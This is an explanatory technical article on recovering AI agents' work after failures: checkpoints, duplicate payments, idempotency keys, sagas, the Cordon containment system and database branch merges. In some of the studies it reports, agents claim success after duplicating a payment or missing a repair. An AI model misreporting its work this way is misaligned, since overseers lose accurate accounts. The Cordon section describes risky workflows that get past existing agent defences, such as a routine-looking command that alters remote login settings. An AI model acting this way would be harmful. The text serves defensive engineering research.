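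The user or agent also has to choose the right checkpoint, which may be much earlier than the point where the failure becomes visible. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was 67 per cent of the run. Rolling back to just before the visible failure would usually restore a state that already contained the error.

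### How Wu and colleagues tested 1,735 runs

Wu and colleagues took 241 task traces from TerminalBench, which covers command-line work such as programming and configuring systems, and 106 from AgentBench that involved shell commands, databases or a simulated household. They ran all 347 tasks on each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), for a total of 1,735 executions. They didn't test Claude Code.

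Agents did much of the analysis, in four stages:

1. One agent ran the task to the end and collected its log and checkpoints.
2. Another worked out what each step had read and changed, and which of these things each checkpoint covered. It marked anything that could make the task fail or alter its outcome.
3. A third applied a rule for each type of failure and listed possible cases.
4. A fourth restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery function and checked whether each problem really occurred. Where necessary, it repeated the later steps.

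The five types of failure can all happen when the recovery function works exactly as designed:

- Missing state means that the checkpoint leaves out something the agent still needs. The shop's agent checks a new price list and notes that it is correct. After a crash, the note survives but the price list doesn't, and the agent publishes an older list that nobody has checked.
- Mismatched parts come from different moments. The agent repairs the checkout page and its tests pass. A rollback restores the page from before the repair and the conversation from after the tests, so the agent releases the broken page as tested.
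- A changed outside world makes restored information out of date. A list of employees who receive the sales report may still include someone who left after the checkpoint.
- A different outcome on repetition can reverse a decision. The agent tests 50 orders chosen at random and finds a fault. After a rollback it tests another 50, finds nothing and releases the faulty code.
- A forgotten outside effect is something that the agent has done but no longer has a record of. The agent orders 500 gold membership cards from a printer. A rollback removes the record of the order, and the agent orders 500 more.

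The counts below are out of 347 executions for each system. One execution could show several types of failure.

| System | Missing state | Mismatched parts | Changed outside world | Different outcome | Forgotten outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
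| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| **Share of all 1,735** | **67.2%** | **28.2%** | **11.4%** | **67.7%** | **2.3%** |

### Why E2B had no missing or mismatched state

An E2B snapshot saves files and memory together, so nothing inside the sandbox is missing and all of it comes from the same time. The other four systems save only some of the state that a task uses, and 84 per cent of their executions had missing state.

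E2B's zeros apply only to what is inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues note that a machine snapshot can also miss the agent's own records if the agent framework stores them outside that machine. An operator who runs the agent's conversation on one computer and its commands in an E2B sandbox still has to restore both to the same moment.

LangGraph and CrewAI had no mismatched parts because they save their own state at a single moment and don't save files at all. Lost files are counted as missing state instead. Hermes and Cline save files but can restore them separately from the conversation, and about 70 per cent of their executions had mismatched parts. A Cline user who always restores both together would probably see far fewer mismatches.

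The overall rates therefore depend heavily on which systems the team chose. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the systems take checkpoints at different times. CrewAI, for example, had no problems caused by changes in the outside world, because it took its checkpoints before the agent had relied on anything outside. A checkpoint that early can't contain outdated information, but restoring it discards more work.

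### What counts as a failure

The team counted a difference as a failure if it could affect the task, but didn't measure how often an agent went on to produce a wrong result. This limitation matters most for the most common type of failure, a different outcome, because the validating agent repeated the later steps three times from the same checkpoint and language models often vary their answers. A different outcome may be an improvement, since people often roll back because the first attempt failed. It is dangerous when an earlier approval or test result is still applied to the new attempt.

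Vague instructions made such differences more likely. If the restored plan didn't specify whether to test or edit first, small variations in the model's output could lead to different actions. Vague references to time also caused problems. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' records that depended on the outside situation, including 222 uses of "now". An agent that writes "customers who joined today" instead of giving the date will select different customers if it resumes from that note the next day.

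The team checked the agents' labels by hand for all executions and found few errors. For missing state, 96.6 per cent of the reported cases were correct, and removing the false alarms would lower the rate from 67.2 to about 65 per cent. However, the same team wrote the definitions, and other people might disagree about which differences matter.

### Why 2.3 per cent is too low

The benchmarks gave agents few chances to cause outside effects, such as payments, so cases where an agent forgot one look rare. Most tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments.

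Detection errors explain very little of the low figure. The manual check found that the agents had missed about one in ten cases of this type. Including those would raise the total from 40 to about 44, or 2.5 per cent. The choice of tasks matters far more. In Waghmare and Sufi's survey, more than a third of agents' tools could change something outside the agent. An agent that sends invoices and emails would have many more such effects to forget than one that repairs Python code.

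Wu and colleagues therefore built a separate test of 96 workflows in which the agent always had to make a lasting change outside the system. In one version of each workflow, the agent acted and then saved a record of the action. In the other, it saved the record first. The team caused a failure between the two steps and resumed from the latest checkpoint. They counted a recovery as failed if the agent repeated an action or skipped one it had not yet taken.

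| Type of action | Workflows | Failed when acting first | Failed when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| **All** | **96** | **90 (93.8%)** | **93 (96.9%)** |

These figures show that changing the order doesn't help when an interruption comes at the worst possible moment. The team interrupted every workflow at that moment, so the figures don't measure how often agents pay twice in ordinary use.

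### One payment, two wrong orders

Suppose the shop's agent has to pay a supplier €400, and the program crashes between the payment and its record:

| Stage | Pay first | Record first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | The bank sends €400 | The agent marks the invoice as paid |
| After the restart | The agent finds the invoice marked unpaid | The agent finds the invoice marked paid |
| Next action | The agent pays again | The agent moves on |
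| Result | The supplier has €800 | The supplier has nothing |

If the agent pays first and then records the payment, it finds "unpaid" after a crash just before or just after the payment, but it should pay only in the first case. If it records the payment first and then pays, it finds "paid" in both cases and has the same problem. No rule that uses only the agent's own record can give the right answer in both cases.

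The agent could save "payment started" before paying and "paid" afterwards. If it found only "payment started" after a crash, it would have reason to investigate, but it couldn't tell from its own record whether the bank had sent the money.

Programmers faced this choice long before agents. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* calls the two options "at-least-once" and "at-most-once". By default, Amazon's software for long-running workflows reruns an interrupted step. For card payments, AWS recommends recording that the step has started before running it, and turning retries off. An interrupted payment then produces an error, and someone has to find out whether the customer was charged. This is safer than the record-first version in the table, where the invoice looks paid and nobody has a reason to check.

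Frameworks differ in whether they repeat finished work when a run resumes, and their documentation can be wrong about it. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks using fixed programs instead of language models. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated finished work after a crash but not after a planned pause. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated finished steps even though its documentation said it wouldn't.

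Khan also found that the gap between an action and its record can cause the action to be repeated even without a crash. When several programs resumed the same LangGraph workflow at once after a person's approval, nearly all of them carried out the approved action, because each had started before another could record that the approval was used. The longer the action took, the longer the gap lasted. A single approval from the shop's owner could therefore lead the agent to pay the same invoice several times.

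### Asking the bank before paying again

An agent that suspects a payment was already attempted can ask the bank whether it went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services. In some runs, the service carried out a request but its confirmation never arrived. The six strongest models, which Li had told to do everything exactly once, usually checked first and repeated the action in only 0.5 per cent of these cases.

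That result is encouraging, but Li's agents had seen an error message that gave them a reason to check. A rollback can remove both the action and the error from the conversation, returning the agent to a point where the payment looks like its next task.

Checking also fails if the first request is still on its way. The bank has no payment on record yet, so the agent sends another request, and both arrive. The same strong models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of these cases. In 90 per cent of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

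Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the delay has a known limit. A lost request and a slow one look identical until the slow one arrives. If an agent resends a lost payment after ten minutes, it will also send a second payment whenever the first takes longer than that. In one test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, 16 per cent of runs produced a duplicate even with a one-hour wait before checking.

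The bank can prevent duplicate payments by accepting an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent attaches to every attempt at the same payment. The bank carries out only one request with that code. When Li made every service accept such keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or used a different key for the second.

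A rollback can also cause a duplicate payment. AWS advises developers to create the idempotency key in a separate, saved step before the payment, so that every retry uses the same key. But if the user goes back to a checkpoint from before that step, the agent creates a new key, and the bank treats the second request as a new payment.

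## Delaying or reversing payments and messages: the Cordon system

An idempotency key can stop a duplicate payment, but it doesn't help if the first payment was a mistake. The operator can hold a payment until someone has checked it, or let it go through and offset it later. Cordon, a research system published in June 2026, holds back an agent's external effects until Cordon has checked the whole task. Sagas, a database technique from 1987, let each step take effect immediately and pair it with another step that can offset it.

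### Which effects can wait, and which can be offset

An operator can withhold an effect if the agent can carry on without its result. An effect can be offset if a later action puts the people concerned roughly back where they were. Four examples show how the two properties combine:

| Effect | Can it wait for approval? | What can offset it later? | What remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Yes | A new charge, if the customer agrees | Any money the customer keeps |
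| Published software package | Yes | Withdrawing it and publishing a corrected version | Copies that other people have installed |
| Leaked password | Depends on how it leaks | A new password | Anything a stranger did with the old one |
| Email | Yes | Very little | What the reader has learned |

A wrong refund is harder to correct than a wrong charge, because the shop normally needs the customer's consent to take the money back.

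The leaked password is the most awkward case. An email containing it can wait in a queue, but a web search can't, because the agent needs the results to continue. The owner can still change the password after the search. If the search contains a customer's home address, there is no similar remedy, so the leak has to be prevented.

### How Cordon handles an outage

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains its system using the example of an agent that investigates an outage. Suppose the shop's checkout stops working. The agent reads the application's logs, summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. The logs contain an API key, which is a password that one program uses to access another. Each action looks reasonable by itself, but together they could expose the key to everyone in the channel.

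Cordon intercepts every tool call and treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. The agent reads the logs. Cordon labels the result as containing a secret.
2. The agent summarises the logs. Cordon records that the summary comes from them.
3. The agent writes its note. Cordon saves the note in a shadow copy of the project, where the agent can read it. The real project doesn't change.
4. The agent sends the Slack message. Cordon puts it in an outbox instead, along with its destination, its sources and an idempotency key.
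5. Cordon checks the task as a whole. It traces the message back through the summary to the logs, and finds that nobody has authorised the channel to receive secrets.
6. Cordon cancels the message and discards the shadow copy, or asks a person to decide. An approval covers only this message, to this channel, for a limited time.

If the task had passed the check, Cordon would have moved the note into the real project and released the message.

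A filter that searches outgoing text for the key would miss an encoded copy. Cordon doesn't have to recognise the key, because it tracks where the message's contents came from. But the same rule can stop a harmless message. If the agent learned from those logs that a certificate had expired and tried to send a message saying so, someone would have to approve it, because the logs also contain a secret.

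A shell command's text may not show which files it will change, so Cordon runs each command in a temporary copy of the project, with no network access by default, and then treats every changed file as a pending change. Cordon copies files in full rather than using copy-on-write, so commands take longer to start in a large project.

### 45 of 45 workflows, and who chose them

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining five kinds of risk with nine kinds of existing defence. The risks were changing a sensitive file directly, changing one through a command, sending out a secret, uploading data derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once. The defences included prompt-level guards, tool checks, sandbox policies and output filters. In one workflow, an agent looking into a checkout problem runs a helper command that looks routine but also changes the machine's remote login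 settings.

| Protection | Stopped before release | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Each workflow tested one kind of defence, so each kind had only five chances. The score of 14 therefore doesn't measure how well the nine defences would work together. An operator who combined a sandbox, an output filter and a tool check might stop more.

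Cordon's perfect score also partly reflects the test's design. The team wrote workflows that are dangerous only when several steps are combined, which is the problem it built Cordon to solve. It also used Cordon's own rules to define a violation. The test is therefore good evidence that Cordon enforces its rules, but weak evidence that the rules cover what goes wrong in practice.

The five risks don't include wrong payments, for instance. A refund of €500 instead of €50 contains no secret and deletes nothing, so Cordon would release it unless the operator had set a limit or required approval for refunds. Cordon's guarantees also don't cover plugins whose effects it can't observe. All 45 workflows were risky, so the results don't measure how often Cordon would stop a safe one.

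The average task took 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and always received it, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. The team's figures imply a wait of about 12 seconds per approval. A shop owner who is asleep would take far longer to respond.

The team measured rollback separately, in 15 trials based on five scripted failures. Cordon passed all 15 and took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back, while three ways of undoing the changes with Git took 11 to 22 milliseconds. Two of the Git methods left a median of 73 differences in the files, mostly because they ignore files that Git doesn't track. The third also deleted untracked files, but it didn't restore changed file permissions and failed 3 trials.

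Cordon's rollback took only 4.17 milliseconds because Cordon does most of the work beforehand. The full sequence of failed step, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git. The rollback only discards local changes that Cordon hasn't yet released, and it can't recall a message that has left the outbox.

### A travel booking as a saga

Some actions can't wait for a check at the end of the task. An agent that delays booking a seat may lose it to someone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with a similar problem in databases, where a transaction that reserves several flights and waits for the customer's answer after each one can lock the booking data for a long time. They proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, called a saga, in which each transaction takes effect immediately.

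Each step T has a compensating step C. For a saga of n steps, the system guarantees one of two outcomes:

- Every step succeeds: T1, T2, …, Tn.
- The steps succeed only as far as Tj, and the system then offsets them in reverse order: T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

Suppose a customer wants a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and the flight has 40 free seats:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Book the flight | 39 seats are free |
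| T2 | Book the hotel | The customer has a room |
| T3 | Book the car | Fails because no cars are left |
| C2 | Cancel the hotel | The room is free again |
| C1 | Cancel the flight | One more seat is free |

The order is reversed because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

Cancelling the flight has to add one seat to the current number of free seats, not restore the old number of 40. If another customer booked a seat in the meantime, 38 seats were free before the cancellation and 39 are free after it. Writing back 40 would let the airline sell one seat twice. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) states more generally that compensation produces a consistent state, but not necessarily the one that would have existed if the cancelled transaction had never happened.

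The last step needs no compensating step, because the saga is complete once that step succeeds. An operator can therefore end the saga with an action that nothing can offset, such as the confirmation email.

A system can also recover by going forward. If a step will eventually succeed, the system can save its progress and keep retrying without canceling anything. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest this for calculating interest on bank accounts. Retrying wouldn't help when the step can't succeed, such as when a rental company has run out of cars.

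### Compensation when the agent chooses the steps

A programmer writes a saga's steps and their compensations in advance, but an agent decides its steps as it runs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, May 2026) solves this by recording every tool call and its result in a log. If a call fails and the failure looks temporary, RAC tries again. If that doesn't work, it looks for another tool that can do the same job. If it finds none, it works backwards through the log and compensates for everything the agent has done.

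To cancel a flight, RAC must identify `cancel_flight` as the tool that reverses `book_flight` and give it the confirmation number from the original booking. Developers can specify this in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to work it out. After a rollback, RAC reports to the agent what it has cancelled. Without this report, the agent could go on to charge a fee for a change that RAC had reversed.

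The team tested RAC mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google. On simulated airline tasks, agents succeeded 97 per cent of the time with RAC and 82 per cent without it. A harder test asked the agent to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two:

| System | Clean result with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clean result with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
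| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with written recovery instructions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

SagaLLM is an earlier system in which a language model plans the steps, and the actions that would undo them, before starting. RAC did best, but it cleaned up properly in only two of six attempts at a task that needed just two cancellations. A stronger model didn't help, though three runs per model are too few to show that it made things worse.

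Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times as efficient as recovery led by a language model, in both time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). But on the group booking with Gemini, RAC used about twice as many tokens as SagaLLM. The team had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so the comparison may understate SagaLLM's performance.

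RAC has a more serious weakness for messages. If it can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. The team chose this rule because many harmless tools, such as a command that prints text, have no opposite. But an email tool usually has no opposite either, so RAC can finish a rollback without reporting an error even though the wrong email is still in a customer's inbox.

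### STRATUS and failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies reversal to the repair of cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third tries to fix it. A rule called transactional no-regression lets the agents experiment as long as a failed attempt doesn't leave the service worse than before. To follow the rule, the system records the agents' actions in order and undoes them in reverse if a repair fails.

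*STRATUS* reports a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old. The figure also compares complete systems, so it measures more than the benefit of undoing failed repairs.

Cloud repairs suit this method because many of them change settings, which an agent can change back. But if a bad repair takes the shop offline for five minutes, undoing it won't bring back the customers who left. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review published in November, includes STRATUS among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

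### One refund, one key

A compensating step can go wrong in the same way as a payment. Suppose the shop cancels order 1182 and owes the customer €40:

1. The agent saves a refund request with the idempotency key `refund-1182`.
2. It sends the request. The payment company refunds €40 and stores the key with its reply.
3. The agent's machine crashes before the reply arrives.
4. After the restart, the agent finds a request without a reply and sends it again with the same key.
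5. The payment company recognises the key. It pays nothing more and repeats its original reply.

Without the key, the agent would have to guess at step 4, as in the 96 workflows that Wu and colleagues interrupted.

A key based on the order number can also prevent a duplicate refund after a rollback. If the user returns to a checkpoint from before step 1, the agent will create `refund-1182` again, whereas a random key would be different. A second, legitimate refund on the same order then needs its own key, which the agent could create, for example, by adding the returned item's number. The protection lasts only as long as the payment company stores the key.

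Cordon stores a key with every message in its outbox. After a crash, it resends a dispatched message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for a person to review. The shop avoids duplicates this way, but some customers may wait for a message until the review is done.

Li found that agents may forget a key or change it. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes building keys, action logs and automatic compensation into the reusable skills that agents call, so that the model doesn't have to manage them.

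### When the agent needs the reply

Withholding works well for a message at the end of a task, but less well for one in the middle. The travel agent can't choose hotel dates until the airline confirms the flight, and the airline can't confirm a booking that is still waiting in an outbox.

The operator can get around this by releasing the booking early, which gives the agent a real reply, but the booking then goes through without the check at the end. The operator can also give the agent a made-up reply so that it can continue, but the rest of its plan may fail if the real flight is full. Some services offer a better option, such as a temporary hold on a seat or on money in the customer's account.

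Cordon's tests on ordinary tasks don't show how serious this problem is. Agents scored 90.0 per cent on τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it, and 100 per cent on Terminal-Bench either way. But τ-bench simulates customer service and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line work, so neither involves waiting for a real airline or bank.

A withheld message can also become outdated. If the shop's agent writes to a customer on Friday about a late parcel and the owner doesn't approve the email until Monday, the parcel may already have arrived.

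### When a cancellation fails or comes too late

Compensations can also fail, for example because the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed or the cancellation program has a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem recognised that the system can then neither complete the saga nor cancel it. They suggested providing a second version of the program or asking a programmer to repair the first. They admitted that relying on people was inelegant but considered it practical, since a stuck saga doesn't lock any data that others need.

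RAC's published procedure stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. If the hotel refuses to cancel, RAC doesn't try to cancel the flight, so the customer has to deal with both bookings.

Other people may also act on a step before the system offsets it. Someone who saw that the flight was full may have bought a ticket from another airline. If the shop's warehouse has already sent the goods, refunding the order leaves the customer with both the goods and the money. The method in the 1990 paper on compensation deliberately leaves other people's completed transactions in place. This protects customers who were not involved in the mistake, but it also preserves decisions that people made because of the mistake. Withholding an action avoids this problem because nobody else sees the action until someone has approved it.

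### Rollback in 27 of 435 works

Few researchers have tested any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27, about 6 per cent, offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information. None reported how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what it cost.

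The 6 per cent is a rough guide. Surveys, benchmarks and old psychology papers in the collection lower the share because they had no reason to offer rollback, but Ding and colleagues also searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, which raises it. The share grew from zero among works from 2023 to just under a tenth among those from 2026.

The gap is largest in finance, law and security, where mistakes do the most damage. None of the systems or benchmarks the survey covers in these fields tests whether an agent can reverse a trade, a court filing or a grant of access after the permission for it turns out to be invalid.

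## Merging a branch into a database that has moved on: Dolt

An operator can delete a disposable copy with one command, but keeping its results is harder. While the agent works on the copy, customers keep placing orders and changing their addresses in the live database. Programmers call these later changes drift. When the agent finishes, someone has to combine its changes with the customers' changes to the same data. Dolt can do much of this automatically, while Neon deliberately offers no merge.

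### One stock record, four answers

Suppose the shop's database lists 10 teapots. An agent working on a database branch compares this with a fresh warehouse count, which found 12, and adds 2. Meanwhile, customers buy 4 teapots, so the live figure falls from 10 to 6. The shelf now holds 8. The shop could combine the two figures in four ways:

| Method | Stock afterwards | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
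| Overwrite the live value with the branch's | 12 | The shop can sell 4 teapots it doesn't have |
| Keep the live value | 6 | Two teapots sit on the shelf unsold |
| Three-way merge | Conflict | Someone has to decide |
| Repeat "add 2" on the live database | 8 | Correct |

A three-way merge compares both versions with their common ancestor, which here is the original value of 10. If only one side had changed the figure, the merge would take that side's value. The merge stops because both sides changed it.

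Repeating the operation works because "add 2" is still right after the sales, just as adding one seat back to the cancelled flight was. But it has to run exactly once, since a second run would give 10. The count also has to date from the same moment as the branch. If the staff had counted after the four sales, they would have found 8 teapots, and the agent would have compared that with the branch's 10 and subtracted 2. Repeating that subtraction on the live database would give 4.

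### How Dolt merges rows and columns

DoltHub's *Three-way Merge in a SQL Database* (2024) explains how Dolt, which DoltHub develops, merges two branches:

1. Dolt finds the closest commit that both branches descend from.
2. It merges the table layouts, and someone resolves any conflicts between them.
3. It matches rows by primary key, the value that identifies each row, such as a customer number. If only one side changed a row, Dolt takes that change.
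4. If both sides changed a row, Dolt compares it column by column. Someone resolves any conflicts that remain.
5. It checks the result against the database's own rules, such as the rule that every order must belong to an existing customer.

For the shop, this gives the following results:

| Agent's branch | Live database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a tier column | Adds a country column | Both columns |
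| Sets customer 7's tier to gold | Changes customer 7's phone number | Both changes |
| Sets teapots to 12 | Sales reduce teapots to 6 | Conflict |
| Deletes customer 8 | Customer 8 places an order | Rule violation |

Dolt puts each conflict in a table that anyone can query. For the teapots, the row contains the ancestor's value (10), the live value (6) and the branch's value (12). Dolt's two automatic options, "ours" and "theirs", would choose 6 or 12, both of which are wrong. According to DoltHub's *Merges*, teams can also resolve conflicts with their own SQL, so the shop could calculate stock as the live value plus the branch value minus the ancestor's value. This gives 6 + 12 − 10 = 8, but the same rule wouldn't make sense for a price or a phone number.

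By default, Dolt refuses to commit a merge until someone has resolved every conflict. Since 2025, it can list the conflicts before the merge runs, according to DoltHub's *Previewing Merge Conflicts* (2025). This lets an operator see how far a branch has diverged without changing anything.

The column comparison can get quantities wrong, because Dolt reports no conflict when both sides change a value to the same number. Suppose there are 10 teapots, and the agent writes off a broken one while a customer buys another. Both sides now have 9, so the merge gives 9, but only 8 teapots are left. According to DoltHub, Dolt merges overlapping transactions by the same rules, so two simultaneous purchases could presumably cause the same error. Storing each sale and correction as a separate row and calculating the stock from those rows avoids the problem.

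If an agent resolves a conflict in a table's layout by choosing "theirs", Dolt takes the whole table from that side, including its data. On the orders table, this would remove every order placed since the branch began, although those orders would remain in Dolt's history.

Ang and colleagues didn't test merging into a busy database, because their benchmark assumes that nobody else is using the data.

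### Neon discards the data and reruns the migration

Neon's developers consider automatic merges of databases "unsafe and ambiguous", according to Neon's *Promote from dev to prod without conflict*. Their recommended method is to treat the branch as a place to test a migration:

1. The agent writes the loyalty-tier migration and runs it on a branch.
2. The owner reviews the script and the test results.
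3. The owner runs the same script on the live database.
4. The owner deletes the branch and all its data.

This suits the loyalty tier because the script works out each customer's tier from past orders. When it runs on the live database, it also counts orders that arrived after the branch was created, so a customer who has recently spent enough to qualify becomes gold.

Deleting the branch loses any work that exists only as data. If the agent has looked up the missing countries of 4,000 old accounts one at a time, it has to save the answers in a script first. Preferably, the script fills in a country only where it is still missing, so that it doesn't overwrite one that a customer has entered in the meantime.

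Neon's *Move changes from a branch to production* also describes ways to copy rows directly, but presents them as a recovery method. Its sample command replaces the live value wherever a row already exists, which would set the teapots to 12.

Netlify, a web hosting company, shows users which rows differ between a branch and production and lets them select the ones to apply all at once. Netlify's *Data changes* warns that a row marked "modified" may be two separate new rows with the same identifier. For example, if the branch and production each give the number 5001 to a new customer, applying the branch's row overwrites the real customer. Dolt would report a conflict because it compares both versions with their common ancestor, which had no customer 5001. Randomly generated customer numbers make such collisions extremely unlikely.

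Migrations can become outdated too. In an example from Prisma's *Ship risky schema changes without a shared staging database*, two developers write migrations for the same starting layout. Once one merges, the other's migration may fail or only partly apply. Prisma, which sells database tools, now records the layout each migration expects and refuses to run it on any other. This check detects changes to the tables but not to the data in them. A migration that makes the country field compulsory may pass on Monday's branch and fail on Thursday because someone has since imported accounts without a country. The owner can reduce this risk by testing the migration again on a new branch just before the release.

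### Rebasing and resetting a branch

An agent that works for days can also update its branch as it goes by rebasing, which moves the branch's starting point to the latest version of the main database and keeps the branch's own changes. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small database that can do this and runs inside a web browser. Rebasing alone doesn't correct the teapot count, because the branch still stores the agent's change as the number 12, not as an instruction to add 2. The agent also has to rerun any tests it ran before the rebase, because they used the old data.

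Resetting replaces everything on the branch with the latest live data and leaves no backup branch, according to Neon's *Reset from parent*. After a reset, the branch shows 6 teapots, and the agent can add 2 and get 8. The reset destroys any work the agent hasn't saved as scripts. Neon also refuses to reset a branch that has child branches, so an agent comparing several attempts has to delete the child branches first.

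### Two doctors and nobody on call

A merge can also succeed and still produce a state that neither side would have allowed. Suppose a hospital requires at least one doctor to be on call, and Alice and Bob both are. Two agents handle requests for leave, each in its own database branch:

| | Alice | Bob | Doctors on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor | On call | On call | 2 |
| First agent's branch | Off | On call | 1 |
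| Second agent's branch | On call | Off | 1 |
| After the merge | Off | Off | 0 |

Each agent checked that another doctor was on call before granting leave. They changed different rows, so Dolt finds no conflict.

Database researchers call this write skew. Two transactions read the same data and change different parts of it, and together they break a rule that neither would break alone. Pachot (2024), in *The Doctor's On-Call Shift example and a Normalized Relational Schema*, credits the hospital example to Martin Kleppmann's book *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*. PostgreSQL allows write skew at its "repeatable read" setting, where each transaction works from a snapshot. Its strictest setting, "serializable", also tracks which rows each transaction's changes depended on. *Demos4. Serializable* shows PostgreSQL cancelling the second doctor's request at this setting, so the request has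 to start again.

A branch merge can't do this because it compares only what each agent wrote. Neither branch records that the first agent relied on Bob being on call.

Code has the same problem when one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that agents declare what they have read as well as what they have changed, or that the software coordinating them infer both.

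Until databases record this for branches, the operator has to recheck the rules after merging. Dolt rechecks the rules declared in the database, though it took several versions to do so correctly. DoltHub's *Data Merge is Different* (2023) describes a merge in which one branch adds a price limit and the other adds new rows. Early versions of Dolt checked only the incoming changes, so they could miss new rows on the receiving branch that broke the limit.

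An ordinary rule of this kind applies to one row at a time, so it can't require that at least one doctor be on call. The hospital needs to run a query that counts the doctors on call, and reject the merge if there are none. If another change is made between the check and the commit, the problem can return. The hospital could also have the second agent repeat its whole operation on the merged database, checking that someone else is on call before removing Bob. The check would now fail, so Bob would stay on call.

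### How often agents' work goes stale

Most of the evidence concerns code. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 pull requests by AI agents into their target branches and found conflicts in 27.67 per cent. The sample contained only unmerged pull requests, so the rate for all agents' work is probably lower. Conflicts were more common in larger pull requests, rising from about 10 per cent of those with around 2 changed lines to nearly 30 per cent of those with around 25.

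Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, merged pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time, using one pair per repository. Conflicts occurred in 19.8 per cent of the 601 pairs from the same coding product and 41.7 per cent of the 115 pairs from different products. Few repositories had pairs from different products, so the products may not explain the difference. In about two-fifths of the conflicts, the agents disagreed about whether a file should exist or had each created their own version of it.

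Both studies counted only conflicts that Git can detect. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts that Git cannot detect. They built ten pairs of tasks in which two agents could interfere with each other and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13 per cent of runs ended in a state that the agents could have produced by working one after the other. In one case, an agent listed the services that were running a faulty version of a program and then repaired them. Between those two steps, another agent copied the faulty version into a new service, so the repair missed it. Both agents reported success.

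These agents shared one live system, and the team chose the tasks to cause trouble, so the 13 per cent figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. But the two agents in the example changed different things, so merging separate copies would not have detected the error either.

The team also tried cancelling an agent's work after a conflict and starting it again. This made the results much more reliable, but used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time and took slightly longer. A better remedy was to tell the affected agent what had changed and let it repair only the part that depended on the change. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, though the agent misjudged the change in 5 of 100 runs.

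Agents need this information because their conversations become outdated along with their copies. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, changed a file just after an agent had read it, in 40 question-answering tasks. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly:

| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
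| A warning that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A list of the changes, which it had to read | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Old text corrected or removed from its conversation | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models scored 40 when the file didn't change. The team designed the tasks so that the outdated fact would usually lead to a wrong answer, and the agents couldn't run shell commands to investigate. Still, the results suggest that resetting a database branch isn't enough. If the conversation still contains a count of 10 teapots in the shop, the agent may keep using it, even after a warning.

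None of these four studies merged database branches, so there is still little evidence on how often agents' data conflicts with live data.

### Restoring yesterday's database loses today's orders

Drift also causes trouble when a mistake reaches the live database and the operator restores a snapshot, because this erases the valid work done since it was taken along with the mistake. A shop would lose every order placed between the snapshot and the restore.

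Suppose the shop receives 20 orders an hour, worth €50 each on average. At 9:00, an agent changes the price of a €40 teapot to €4. The owner notices and restores the database at noon:

| Method | Hours lost | Orders lost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the 2:00 snapshot | 10 | 200 | €10,000 |
| Restore the state just before 9:00 | 3 | 60 | €3,000 |
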